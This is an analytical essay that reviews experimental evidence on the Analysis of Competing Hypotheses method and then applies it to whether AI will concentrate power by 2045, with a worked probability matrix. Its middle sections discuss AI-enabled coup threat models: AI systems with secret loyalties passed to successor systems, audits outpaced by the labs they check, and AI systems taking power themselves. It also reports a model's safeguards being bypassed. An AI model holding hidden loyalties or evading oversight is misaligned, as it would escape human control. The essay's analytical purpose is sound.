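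Control analysts who were better at spotting useful facts also gave more accurate probabilities, but in the ACH group the two were almost unrelated. The ACH group's probabilities were off by an average of 26 percentage points and the control group's by 21, a gap that could be due to chance. Random numbers would have been off by 33. Mandel and colleagues speculate that ACH focuses analysts on one piece of evidence at a time and then combines the pieces with a crude tally. That explanation fits the method's arithmetic, but they had not expected the result and say someone should try to replicate it.

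Four of the 20 control analysts whose method was clear counted only supporting evidence, which is the plainest form of confirmation bias, compared with one of the 25 ACH users. Heuer would have predicted a difference in this direction, but only five people made the error in total, which is too few to conclude much from.

The trial also bears on the argument that structured techniques are worth using because they leave a record others can inspect. Nine of the 25 ACH users reached a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix, and only one applied the scoring scale consistently throughout. Heuer allows analysts to overrule the matrix, but when they do, it no longer shows a reviewer the reasons for the conclusion. Unless the analyst writes down why they overruled it, the record may mislead more than it helps.

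### Evidence of uncertain quality

Real analysts never get a truth serum and a table of exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel wrote six short cases that look more like ordinary police intelligence. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and asked them to decide whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. Each case included a background check, with one answer marked "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants with grades for reliability and credibility.

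These cases have no correct answers, so the researchers checked whether people were consistent with themselves. Before seeing any case, each participant said what probability they attached to "likely", to a completely reliable informant with a completely credible claim, and so on. The researchers then applied Bayes' rule to those numbers to calculate what that person ought to conclude.

The ACH group came no closer to these calculated answers than the control group did. Both groups were far too cautious. Their own figures implied probabilities about 33 points away from fifty-fifty on average, but their answers were only 13 points away. The six cases also formed three pairs in which the roles of gang member and street artist were swapped, so a consistent person's answers should have swapped too. The ACH users' answers differed from a consistent swap by 22 points on average and the control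 group's by 18, a borderline statistically significant difference.

The ACH users also gave weight to evidence they considered worthless. An informant whose claim they rated as no better than a coin toss still moved their scores about a third as much as a source they regarded as certain. The control group filled in no scores, so nobody knows whether its members made the same mistake.

In another experiment from 2020, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin asked mock analysts to judge three hypotheses before and after using ACH. According to Karvetski and Mandel's summary, the participants' probabilities became less coherent, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from a control group's. People in this experiment also counted two perfectly correlated facts separately, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious.

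These two experiments add to the doubts about ACH by testing it with more people and messier evidence. They do not really test confirmation bias, because nothing in the graffiti cases gave participants a favourite answer to defend. The ACH users also had only one introductory slide and the instructions built into each case. Analysts with months of practice might do better, although the British trial gives little reason to expect it.

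### Do analysts show the bias at all?

In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2020) gave 191 law students a criminal case with a main suspect. The students could choose six questions to investigate further from a list of 24, some of which might incriminate the suspect and others clear him. Half the students learned about ACH, and the other half read general information about biases.

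Both groups preferred the questions that might clear the suspect and gave more weight to the exonerating answers. Their ratings of the suspect's guilt did not differ either. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix. Maegherman and colleagues acknowledge that the students showed no bias towards guilt in the first place.

This study is barely evidence about whether ACH reduces bias, though people often list it among ACH's failures. If nobody is biased, a method that reduces bias will produce the same result as one that does nothing, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026), in *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, make this complaint about several studies of related methods, in which researchers tried to reduce a bias they had failed to produce.

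Analysts may not have much confirmation bias to reduce. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, gave 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets a set of problems with two hypotheses and twelve pieces of evidence, each already marked as consistent or inconsistent. They designed the problems so that a person's choices would show which evidence they had used. Of the participants, 66.1% balanced both kinds, 19.4% relied on consistent evidence alone and 14.5% on inconsistent evidence alone. The share who relied on consistent evidence alone, about one in five, was the same as among the British control analysts.

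Dhami and colleagues also varied the credibility of the evidence to see whether people would change their choice when the more credible sources supported a different one. Nearly all of the analysts who weighed both consistent and inconsistent evidence changed their choice, but only a third of those who followed Heuer's rule and relied on inconsistent evidence alone did. That last group had only nine people, so the result is only suggestive.

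These experiments undermine the assumption that an analyst without the technique will simply gather support for a favoured hypothesis. Most didn't, but they were judging invented problems in which they had no stake, and in the Dutch experiment someone else had already decided which evidence was consistent with which hypothesis. An analyst who has defended a view in print for ten years has much more reason to mark a report that contradicts it as "neutral", so the results don't show that analysts are mostly free of confirmation bias.

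The same 2024 paper reports a separate experiment on the layout of the table, with 161 students and staff at a British university. One group saw the standard ACH layout, with hypotheses as columns, a second saw the same table with hypotheses as rows, and a third read the information as plain text. Most people in the standard and text groups chose the answer that results from counting only supporting evidence, while most people who saw hypotheses as rows chose the other answer.

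Dhami and colleagues offer several explanations, including that people read more easily across a row than down a column, and that a row lets them deal with one hypothesis at a time. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It was also a single study with two hypotheses and participants aged 20 on average, and the researchers did not register their plan in advance. But putting hypotheses in rows takes no extra effort, so it seems worth doing unless later research shows that it doesn't help.

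### When the assessor has a side

The best recent test comes from German legal psychology. In some criminal cases a psychologist assesses whether a witness's account is credible, and psychologists may favour whichever side hired them. Otzipka and Volbert tried to reproduce this bias in 159 psychologists and psychology students who knew the field. Each participant first received a letter and the record of a phone call from the party supposedly hiring them (the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court). They all then read the same ambiguous case of suspected child abuse.

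About half then worked through a matrix with three hypotheses: the account was true, it was a deliberate lie, or it was the product of suggestion. The others followed the usual German procedure. Since 1999, German courts have required these experts to consider alternative explanations and try to rule them out, so the experiment compared the matrix with a looser method built on the same idea.

At the end, participants named the evidence they found most compelling. The researchers scored each person's selection from −1 (all of it favouring the defence) to +1 (all of it favouring the alleged victim). Experts on both sides leaned towards the defence on average, as their training encourages, but those hired by the defence leaned further than those hired by the alleged victim's lawyer. The gap between their average scores was 0.14 without the matrix (−0.80 against −0.66) and 0.23 with it (−0.94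 against −0.71).

So there was some bias, and the matrix did not reduce it. The wider gap may well be due to chance, and part of the shift towards the extremes could come from the procedure. Participants in the matrix group deleted any item they had rated the same for every hypothesis, which would tend to remove neutral evidence and leave partisan evidence. Neither the hiring party nor the method made a significant difference to the other outcome, a rating of the witness's credibility from 0 to 100.

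Otzipka and Volbert registered their predictions beforehand and used over three times as many people as the British trial, though fewer than planned. The hiring party had a weak effect that only just reached statistical significance, so there was little bias for any method to remove. Otzipka and Volbert call it premature to reject ACH outright. Still, of all the experiments, this one is closest to judging whether AI will concentrate power, because the assessors there often work for an organisation with a position on the answer. No experiment has shown that a matrix neutralises those loyalties.

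### The defenders' case

In *An evidence-based evaluation of 12 core structured analytic techniques* (2017), Coulthart wrote that ACH was "found to be effective and had a highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues reject this because the studies available by then were tiny, often lacked a suitable control group and had conflicting results. They are right about the evidence base, but their own trial is less decisive than it first appears, for reasons beyond its size.

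One reason is that the control group worked in a similar way. Nobody had taught those analysts ACH, but 20 of the 25 reorganised the information for themselves, and 16 of them drew a matrix. Their instructions also asked them to consider the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, identify the most diagnostic information and explain why they had rejected the alternatives, which is very close to the seventh of Heuer's eight steps. The trial therefore compared a full course in ACH with an improvised version of it. If comparing rival hypotheses side by side helps, both groups benefited.

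The tribe problem also gave participants its four hypotheses and twelve facts, so nobody had the chance to settle on the first explanation that came to mind, and listing the hypotheses again was of little help.

Mandel and colleagues reply to such objections that real problems are murkier in many respects, and that they see no compelling reason why ACH should help with those when it fails on an easy one. This is convincing for weighing evidence, since an analyst who cannot combine twelve exact percentages will not do better with twelve vague reports. It is much less convincing for thinking of hypotheses and keeping track of evidence, because those tasks become difficult only when the problem is large and untidy, which is also when written lists are more useful.

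Another defence of ACH accepts that analysts won't follow all the steps. According to Dhami and colleagues, army intelligence officers in a 2007 study by Trent, Voshell and Patterson resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. Dhami and colleagues also report that in 2021 Stromer-Galley and colleagues built elements of ACH into a web application that leaves analysts some flexibility. This suits how people behaved in the British trial, where most dropped the method's worst rule without being told to. But analysts may also drop the steps they find most uncomfortable, which are the ones meant to counter bias.

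Evidence from practice is more favourable but weaker. RAND's pilot review found a wider range of outcomes in products that used structured techniques. The techniques may help people think of alternatives, a benefit the laboratory tasks could not detect, but the review could not rule out that the analysts who use them were already broad-minded. Coulthart's survey of 80 analysts cannot settle this either. Analysts can report whether they use a technique and what they think of it, but few can know whether their judgments would have been worse without it.

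There is better evidence that another kind of training can reduce confirmation bias. Dhami and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Morewedge and colleagues in which people played a video game that measured their bias, explained it with examples and let them practise with personal feedback. One session reduced the bias immediately, and the effect lasted at least two months. ACH training tells people about the bias and gives them a procedure, but they can't see from a matrix in which rows they favoured their preferred hypothesis. Such feedback might make ACH more effective against the bias, although Otzipka and Volbert mention a 2022 pilot study by Mierzejewski in which adding a practice case and feedback to ACH brought no additional benefit.

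### Which habits the experiments have tested

Of the four habits called confirmation bias, counting only supporting evidence has received by far the most attention. The results for ACH are poor. Among Lehner's participants, ACH reduced the habit in novices but not in experienced people. Nor did ACH reduce it in the German psychologists, who showed at least a mild tendency toward it. The habit was uncommon among the British and Dutch analysts to begin with.

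The effect of ACH on one-sided searching is harder to assess because the law students searched fairly with or without it. Otzipka and Volbert report that in their earlier experiment, from 2025, ACH also failed to improve how people searched for evidence.

Lenz and colleagues found a more hopeful result, although they tested a simple instruction and not the matrix. They gave 293 current and future German police officers a real case in which a Dutch court had convicted an innocent man, then new evidence that he could hardly have reached the scene in time. Officers told to list how this evidence contradicted their first analysis were more likely to propose next steps that would test their assumptions than officers told to list how it supported that analysis. But the two groups rated the man's guilt about the same, at 44 and 43 out of 100, and the effect on next steps disappeared when the researchers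 looked only at officers who had followed all the instructions. It seems possible to change what people plan to look for without changing what they believe, at least in the short run.

Experiments have hardly tested whether ACH stops people from ignoring alternatives, the habit it ought to be best at correcting. Participants in the British trial, the graffiti cases and the German experiment were all given the hypotheses. The exception in the work that Dhami and colleagues review is a pair of papers by Kretz and colleagues, who counted how many hypotheses people came up with. ACH users did not consistently produce more than people using two other techniques. But the participants were 27 junior engineers with no experience of analysis, neither of the other techniques was mainly for testing hypotheses, and some people in the comparison groups knew ACH and may have used it. A proper test would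 give several hundred people an open question, ask half of them to list hypotheses as the columns of a matrix, and count how often each half came up with the true explanation.

Researchers also haven't properly tested whether ACH helps people revise a belief when the evidence for it is discredited. Lehner's participants were slow to change their minds with or without ACH, but they were responding to new evidence, not to the loss of old evidence. The Dutch analysts adjusted well to differences in credibility, but those differences were between separate problems, and the analysts had not yet committed to a conclusion. In these experiments, the researchers never told people who had finished a matrix that one of the reports in it was forged.

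The matrix may do well in such a test because an analyst with a table can delete the forged report's row and add up the columns again, whereas an analyst working from memory has to remember everything the report influenced. But the report may also have influenced the scores in the rows below it, and deleting its row leaves those scores unchanged.

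## Turning the claim that AI will concentrate power into rival hypotheses

"AI will concentrate power" can't be a column in the matrix, because people on both sides already accept it. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to change society slowly, includes concentration of power among the harms AI may bring. Hadshar accepts the claim too. It would come true if a few technology companies got richer and nothing else changed, but that wouldn't settle anything the two sides disagree about.

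It also leaves out how concentrated power is today. 80,000 Hours points out that almost six billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections, but that no country accounts for more than a quarter of world output and global income inequality is falling. Power is concentrated by the first measure and fairly spread out by the other two.

### Fixing the terms

To make the claim testable, an assessor has to specify whose power it concerns, what that power covers, how few people must hold it, by what date, and what would count as an effective check on it. Some of the choices below are arbitrary, and another assessor could reasonably change them, but should do so before looking at the evidence.

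In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs describe the worry as unprecedented power in very few hands, with most people disempowered. That suggests counting people rather than institutions, because "the government" could mean one president or thousands of officials who can each refuse an order. An AI system that reliably follows someone's instructions adds to that person's power. The few who hold power need not be allies. Two dictators with automated armies may deter each other and still leave everyone else with no say.

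In this assessment, power is concentrated if a group can get its way, when it wants to, on each of five decisions that shape the rest: when to use military force, which AI systems to build and who may use them, how to divide income, who governs, and what the public can find out. The definition is limited to these five because nobody could literally make "all the important decisions about the future". The scope is the whole world, since a dictator in one country still has to deal with the others.

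In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a spectrum of how few people could hold power, from "just a handful of people" to a fairly broad set of organisations. A limit of one hundred people falls towards the narrow end. Repeating the assessment with limits of ten and one thousand would show whether the conclusion depends on the number.

The hypotheses describe the world at the end of 2045, so a junta that takes over in 2035 and collapses in 2040 doesn't count. That date leaves plenty of time to test predictions of rapid change and gives slower processes about two decades.

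An *effective check* exists when people outside the group can find out what it is doing and can block it, reverse it or remove the group without needing the group's permission. A check that exists only on paper, such as Russia's elections, which Hadshar mentions, does not qualify. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explicit controls, such as voting, from the implicit influence people have because economies and states need their work. The assessor should therefore count workers who can strike and soldiers who can refuse to fire, as well as courts and voters.

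### Replacing the people a coup needs

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or one person, take over a state. Forethought is a research organisation, and Hadshar works there. The argument has four steps:

1. Seizing power takes many helpers. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and mature democracies rarely have coups because their soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.
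2. AI will surpass top human experts at the skills that matter for seizing power, such as strategic planning and cyber offence, and will control robots that can replace soldiers.
3. Leaders could use such systems in place of the helpers, who might have refused.
4. A small group could therefore stage a coup, even in an established democracy.

Three risk factors support the third step. AI systems could be openly loyal to the head of an institution, for instance if a head of state insists that military systems obey the commander-in-chief. They could also have secret loyalties, which they might pass on to the next generation of systems as they help build it. Finally, a few executives or officials could have exclusive access to AI far stronger than anyone else's. Both kinds of loyalty are dangerous mainly once governments and armies use AI widely, but exclusive access could be dangerous before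 then.

Forethought says the argument doesn't depend strongly on how many leading AI projects there are, on a country's political system, or on whether developers can make AI pursue the goals they intend. If developers can't, a plotter might still succeed for a while, until the AI systems took power for themselves. This outcome differs from a successful human coup, so it needs its own column.

The first step is the best supported, since it describes how coups work now. The second is very uncertain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically. On the third, Forethought accepts that methods for detecting secret loyalties will also improve, but worries that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little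 access to its models.

80,000 Hours treats a coup in one country as at most a step towards extreme concentration. Forethought adds that rapid AI progress might make the leading country so dominant that whoever seized power there could control the rest of the world. An AI-enabled coup that leads to worldwide control is necessarily less likely than an AI-enabled coup somewhere.

### Wealth and public understanding

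Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours includes these coups but adds two other forces, wealth and interference with what people can find out. Its argument about wealth is that if AI can do the work, the owners of the best systems would no longer have to persuade large numbers of people to take part in their projects. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Governments that get most of their revenue from AI companies would also lose a selfish reason to keep their citizens healthy, educated and content.

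In the extreme case, a company or country with a monopoly on the best AI grows until it is richer than everyone else combined. Suppose a company produces 1% of world output, which is more than any company does today. If it grows by 30% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%, it needs almost twenty years to match everyone else combined, and as long again to reach 99% of world output. If it doubles in size every year, it needs about seven years to match everyone else and another seven to reach 99%. A company could therefore overtake the rest of the world by 2045, but only if it keeps growing this fast while rivals try to copy it and governments try to tax it.

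Interference with public understanding is meant to explain why the many people who stand to lose would not stop power from becoming concentrated. Companies and officials might hide what their systems can do, or events might move too fast to follow. AI advisers might favour the companies that built them, and lobbyists might use AI to target individual legislators. Hadshar calls this interference the least studied of the three forces and doubts that it would be enough on its own.

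An assessor should be careful with this part because it can explain away almost anything. The assessor could read public protest as alarm about concentration, and the absence of protest as a sign that someone has misled people. Claims of interference therefore need separate evidence, such as an audit showing that a widely used AI adviser gives slanted answers about its maker.

### Losing influence without a takeover

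Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which nobody has to seize power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. In the United States, workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI systems do the work, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and businesses have less reason to make what workers want. States that no longer need taxpayers or human soldiers have less reason to listen to them.

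Companies and governments that keep people in charge would lose out to those that don't, so the change could go ahead even if most of those involved disliked it. Obvious remedies may also backfire. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, people can still buy things, but they rely for that income on a state that doesn't need their support.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so can be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison is useful but doesn't show that democracy must fail when a government stops needing people's taxes. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one. However, its citizens could still withhold their labour, which people in a fully automated economy couldn't do.

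This argument may lead to an outcome that Hadshar's definition excludes. Kulveit and colleagues think that much of the power could pass to AI systems, which may work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee. A falling share of income for workers would fit both that outcome and rule by a few rich owners. To tell the two apart, an assessor would have to find out whether the owners can still overrule their AI systems.

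### The case that power will stay spread out

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects depend on how fast people put it to use, not on how fast it improves. Somebody has to turn a new method into a product, and then organisations have to change how they work. Electricity's productivity gains took nearly forty years to appear after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, which would give voters, courts and competitors time to respond.

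Part of their evidence is that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now old. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more and said adoption had been faster than the personal computer's. But the dispute is about how much work people hand over to AI, which user counts don't measure. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* directly rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly.

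Slow adoption in offices and hospitals is evidence against scenarios in which AI has to take over most of the economy or the civil service, but much weaker evidence against a coup. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they also accept that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. They are writing about misuse such as cyberattacks, but the point applies equally to a small group with exclusive access to a powerful system.

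In that essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue more persuasively against exclusive access by saying that rivals, especially states, can match the leading AI systems within months, and that the public is at most a few months behind. Forethought agrees that a takeover would be hard if everyone had access to the same capabilities, but thinks a gap of months could become enormous once AI speeds up AI research. If capabilities double every year, a six-month lead makes the leader's systems about 1.4 times as capable as its rivals', but if they double every month, it makes them 64 times as capable. The two sides could therefore agree on the length of the gap and still disagree about whether it matters.

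A lot therefore depends on whether AI can rapidly improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the role of automation in AI research to grow gradually, and 80,000 Hours accepts that the effect may be weak. If so, one company would find it much harder to build a lasting lead or outgrow the world economy. Even then, Hadshar expects significant gaps between developers, because richer organisations can run far more copies of their systems.

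People with power today would also resist losing it. Executives, generals, judges and elected politicians mostly stand to lose if a small group takes over, and would-be dictators might worry that their own AI would turn on them. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, it would be harder to talk other powerful people into giving up their power.

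Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the related complaint that gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, contain feedback that makes things worse but hardly any that slows the process. In these scenarios, people don't organise, strike or revolt, and events unfold in much the same way in China, Europe and the United States despite their very different institutions. As examples of resistance, Jedlička cites the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811–1812, and the screenwriters who fought for rules on AI in 2023.

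This is a good reason to doubt a smooth, worldwide slide into powerlessness, but less clearly a reason to expect power to stay where it is. Jedlička admits that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and imagines a bloc of people who depend on the AI industry and defend it. A violent conflict could end with either side in control. Timing may matter more than whether people resist at all. Screenwriters can strike while studios need writers, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a time when studios no longer need them.

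### Would some concentration make the world safer?

Some people think a degree of concentration would be good. In the case 80,000 Hours sets out for this view, a company with no competitors would be under less pressure to cut corners on safety, a world under one power would have no great-power wars, and fewer people could misuse AI to make biological weapons. 80,000 Hours replies that regulation, international agreements and technical work could reduce the same dangers. The struggle to become the sole power could also make everyone more reckless, and some precautions, such as auditing AI systems for hidden goals, help against takeovers by both humans and AI.

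The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the gentler methods would be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor see a conflict that compromise can't resolve. Containing a superhuman AI might require central control, whereas protecting people from those who use AI for their own ends requires spreading power out.

This is a disagreement about what would be good, so it doesn't belong in a matrix about what will happen. But officials who accept the argument may act on it, so an assessor can treat its popularity among them as evidence without deciding whether they are right. Forethought mentions that a US congressional commission has called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, and advises governments against centralising AI development unless other risks make it necessary.

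### Five outcomes for the end of 2045

These arguments lead to five outcomes. To sort any possible world into exactly one of them, the assessor asks up to three questions:

1. Can any people, few or many, still change the course of most of the five decisions? If not, the outcome is *no human control*.
2. If they can, do one hundred people or fewer settle all the decisions that are still in human hands, with no effective check from anyone else? If so, the concentration is extreme, and if not, it isn't.
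3. If it is extreme, did the group need force, deception or defiance of binding rules to get or keep its position? If so, the outcome is *seizure*, and if not, *dependence*. If it isn't extreme, has power become clearly more concentrated than at the end of 2026? If so, the outcome is *concentrated but checked*, and if not, *spread*.

"Clearly more concentrated" also needs a measure. It could apply if any of four things has happened: one country produces over 35% of world output, one company's revenue exceeds 3% of world output, fewer than 1.5 billion people live in electoral democracies (over two billion do now), or one organisation controls all the most advanced AI. Requiring two of the four would make this outcome harder to reach.

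| Outcome | State of the world at the end of 2045 | Main argument for it |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Power is about as widely spread as now, or more so | Slow adoption and rivals that catch up quickly (Narayanan and Kapoor) |
| Concentrated but checked | Fewer people hold more power, but others can still stop them | AI increases existing inequalities while institutions and opponents resist (Narayanan and Kapoor; Jedlička) |
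| Seizure | At most a hundred people rule unchecked, and needed force, deception or rule-breaking to do so | AI replaces the helpers a coup needs (Forethought) |
| Dependence | At most a hundred people rule unchecked, and got there in any other way | Wealth, and governments that can't do without a few people's AI (80,000 Hours) |
| No human control | People can no longer change most of the important decisions | Economies and states stop needing people (Kulveit and colleagues) |

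If the last outcome were worded as "no human group controls the future", the present would count as both "spread" and "no human control", because power is divided among so many people that no single group has control. To avoid this overlap, the first question is whether people can still change things at all. A world in which war had killed everyone would also count as "no human control", which is odd but leaves no gap in the list.

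None of the five definitions requires that AI caused the outcome. Power might become concentrated because of a war or a financial crisis, and it would be hard to say how much AI contributed. It is easier to estimate the likelihood of each outcome and then ask separately how much AI changes the estimate.

### Two hard cases

A good way to test a set of hypotheses is to invent hard-to-classify cases and see whether two people would assign each one to the same hypothesis.

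Suppose that in 2045 one elected government controls all frontier AI, holds fair elections and obeys its courts. Some people would call this extreme concentration, and others would call it democracy. It counts as "concentrated but checked" if foreign governments can still refuse its demands, perhaps because they have nuclear weapons. If they can't, it still counts as long as voters can remove the leaders and the army's AI systems would obey a court over the president, even though most of the world has no vote.

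Suppose parliament has lawfully approved army systems that put the president's orders above the law, and the president has never taken advantage of this. Elections now happen only with the president's permission, so they aren't an effective check. If nobody else can stop the president either, power is extremely concentrated, even though nobody has seized anything or become rich. "Dependence" therefore has to cover every route except seizure. If the president then cancels an election and uses the army to stay in office, the outcome becomes "seizure".

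The other case is a company whose AI runs every ministry in every major country. If ministries could switch to a rival within months, the company is only a very large contractor, and the outcome is probably "concentrated but checked". If leaving would stop pensions and air defence for years, and ministers rely on the company's own AI for advice about leaving, a few owners may be able to get their way on everything, which is "dependence". If the owners gained this power by giving the systems secret loyalties, it is "seizure". If they merely approve whatever the systems propose and could no longer change the systems, it is "no human control".

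The last three versions might look identical from the outside. Telling them apart would require an audit of the systems and proof that the owners can overrule them. The assessor should therefore report the combined probability of "seizure" and "dependence" as well as the separate figures, because estimating the total doesn't require knowing exactly how the group came to power.

### How a badly drawn list decides the answer

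Somebody who never touches the evidence can still determine much of the result by choosing the columns. A few rules make this harder.

- Include the outcomes you don't expect. A worried analyst might list a coup by a company, a coup by a president and gradual disempowerment. That list has no column for power staying spread out, so, as with the missing fifth tribe, no evidence can ever favour it. A sceptic can do the same by setting "a dictator with an AI army rules the world by 2030" against "existing institutions survive". Almost everything then counts as a win for the sceptic, including a company that no ministry can defy.
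- Describe outcomes, not schools of thought. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort expert opinion into three groups. One expects whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI to dominate everyone else, another expects humanity to lose control of it, and the third expects AI to replace much human work without overturning the existing order. This is a helpful guide to the debate but would make a poor set of columns. The third group includes people who fear extreme concentration of wealth and power, so a world run by a few AI owners could fit either its view or that of the first group.
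- Make sure that only one can be true. "AI becomes superhuman" and "institutions resist" could both happen. If they sit in rival columns, every technical breakthrough will seem to count against the institutions.
- Don't treat the number of columns as evidence. An analyst who gives all five outcomes equal probability puts 40% on extreme concentration, because it has two columns. Merging those two would lower the figure to 25%, and splitting "spread" into three versions instead would lower it to 29%. Even people who don't divide probability equally tend to give a possibility more in total once someone splits it into parts, which psychologists call the unpacking effect.
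- Use names that both sides would accept. "Tyranny" and "checks and balances work" invite people to choose a side before they have read the definitions. 80,000 Hours itself notes that "power grabs" sounds more adversarial than "power concentration".
- Settle the definitions before looking at the evidence, and keep a dated copy. If the assessor later moves the limit from one hundred people to a thousand, a reviewer can then ask which piece of evidence prompted the change.

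## Filling in the matrix: a worked example on AI and power

Once the five outcomes are defined, an assessor fills in each cell of the table by estimating how probable it is that late 2026 would look as it does if the world is heading for that cell's outcome in 2045. This is hard because the evidence comes nineteen years before the outcome. One way to make the estimate is to imagine a hundred histories that end in, say, seizure, and guess in how many of them an observer in 2026 would have seen the same evidence.

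The outcomes go in the rows because, in an experiment by Dhami and colleagues, that layout made people less likely to count only supporting evidence. All the percentages are illustrative rather than measured, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and redo the sum. The figures in a column don't have to add up to 100%, because an event can be likely under every outcome.

| Outcome in 2045 | Open-weight models trail by months (Oct–Dec) | Laboratories hold back models and findings (Apr–Dec) | AI does parts of AI research well (Aug–Oct) | Founders keep voting control of Anthropic (Oct) | Outside evaluators work inside laboratories (Oct–Nov) | Democrats win Congress (Nov) | All six, per 10,000 |
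|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 60% | 50% | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75 |
| Concentrated but checked | 50% | 60% | 30% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 113 |
| Seizure | 45% | 75% | 45% | 50% | 45% | 45% | 154 |
| Dependence | 35% | 70% | 45% | 60% | 45% | 45% | 134 |
| No human control | 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% | 45% | 135 |
| **Extreme concentration against the rest** | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.73 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.91 | **1.5** |

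The last column is the product of the other numbers in the row. For "spread" that is 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.0075, or 75 in 10,000.

The bottom row compares extreme concentration (seizure and dependence together) with the other three outcomes. To calculate it, the assessor has to decide how to divide the probability within each side. In this example, seizure and dependence get equal shares, so their average is 144. Among the other three, "spread" gets 50%, "concentrated but checked" 40% and "no human control" 10%, which gives a weighted average of 96. Dividing 144 by 96 gives 1.5.

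### Rivals a few months behind

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, found that the lag had averaged four months since January.

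Open-weight models lag further behind in hacking skills. Epoch AI's October estimate was 6 to 7 months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months for slightly older models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The leading companies are also close to one another. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at 169 on Epoch AI's capability index and Google's at 166.

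Kapoor and Narayanan would expect short gaps like these, which are more probable in histories where power stays spread out. "Dependence" gets the lowest figure because it usually needs one company to stay ahead for years. "Seizure" gets a higher figure because a president with an obedient robot army doesn't need a lead over any rival.

There are two reasons not to make the column more lopsided. First, a rival who has the weights still needs chips to run them on, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* for November that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Second, the published lag covers only published models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If the leader keeps a model private for three months, a public lag of three months means an actual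 lag of six.

### What the laboratories keep back

The clearest case of a withheld model began in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first AI model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without help. Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

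About five months later the Chinese company Zhipu AI had an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, with strong abilities of the same kind. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time using simple tricks. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3 used security fixes that users had not yet received to produce working attacks on six versions of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each.

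Other cases are milder or too recent to judge. Google let partners use its Gemini 4 Argon model two weeks before the public, according to Mantell and Stewart. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that the two companies restricted access to their findings about weaknesses in cryptography.

Withholding Mythos from the public is likely under every outcome, and only somewhat likelier under seizure (75%) than under "spread" (50%). The episode could be seen as an early version of the exclusive access that Forethought warns about, because for five months one company decided who could use a powerful means of attack and who could defend against it. But a conscientious company in a country with excellent courts would also have kept such a model from the public.

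### Two stories about AI research

If AI can take over AI research, a small lead may become a very large one, so this column matters more than any other. Its evidence is also the hardest to interpret.

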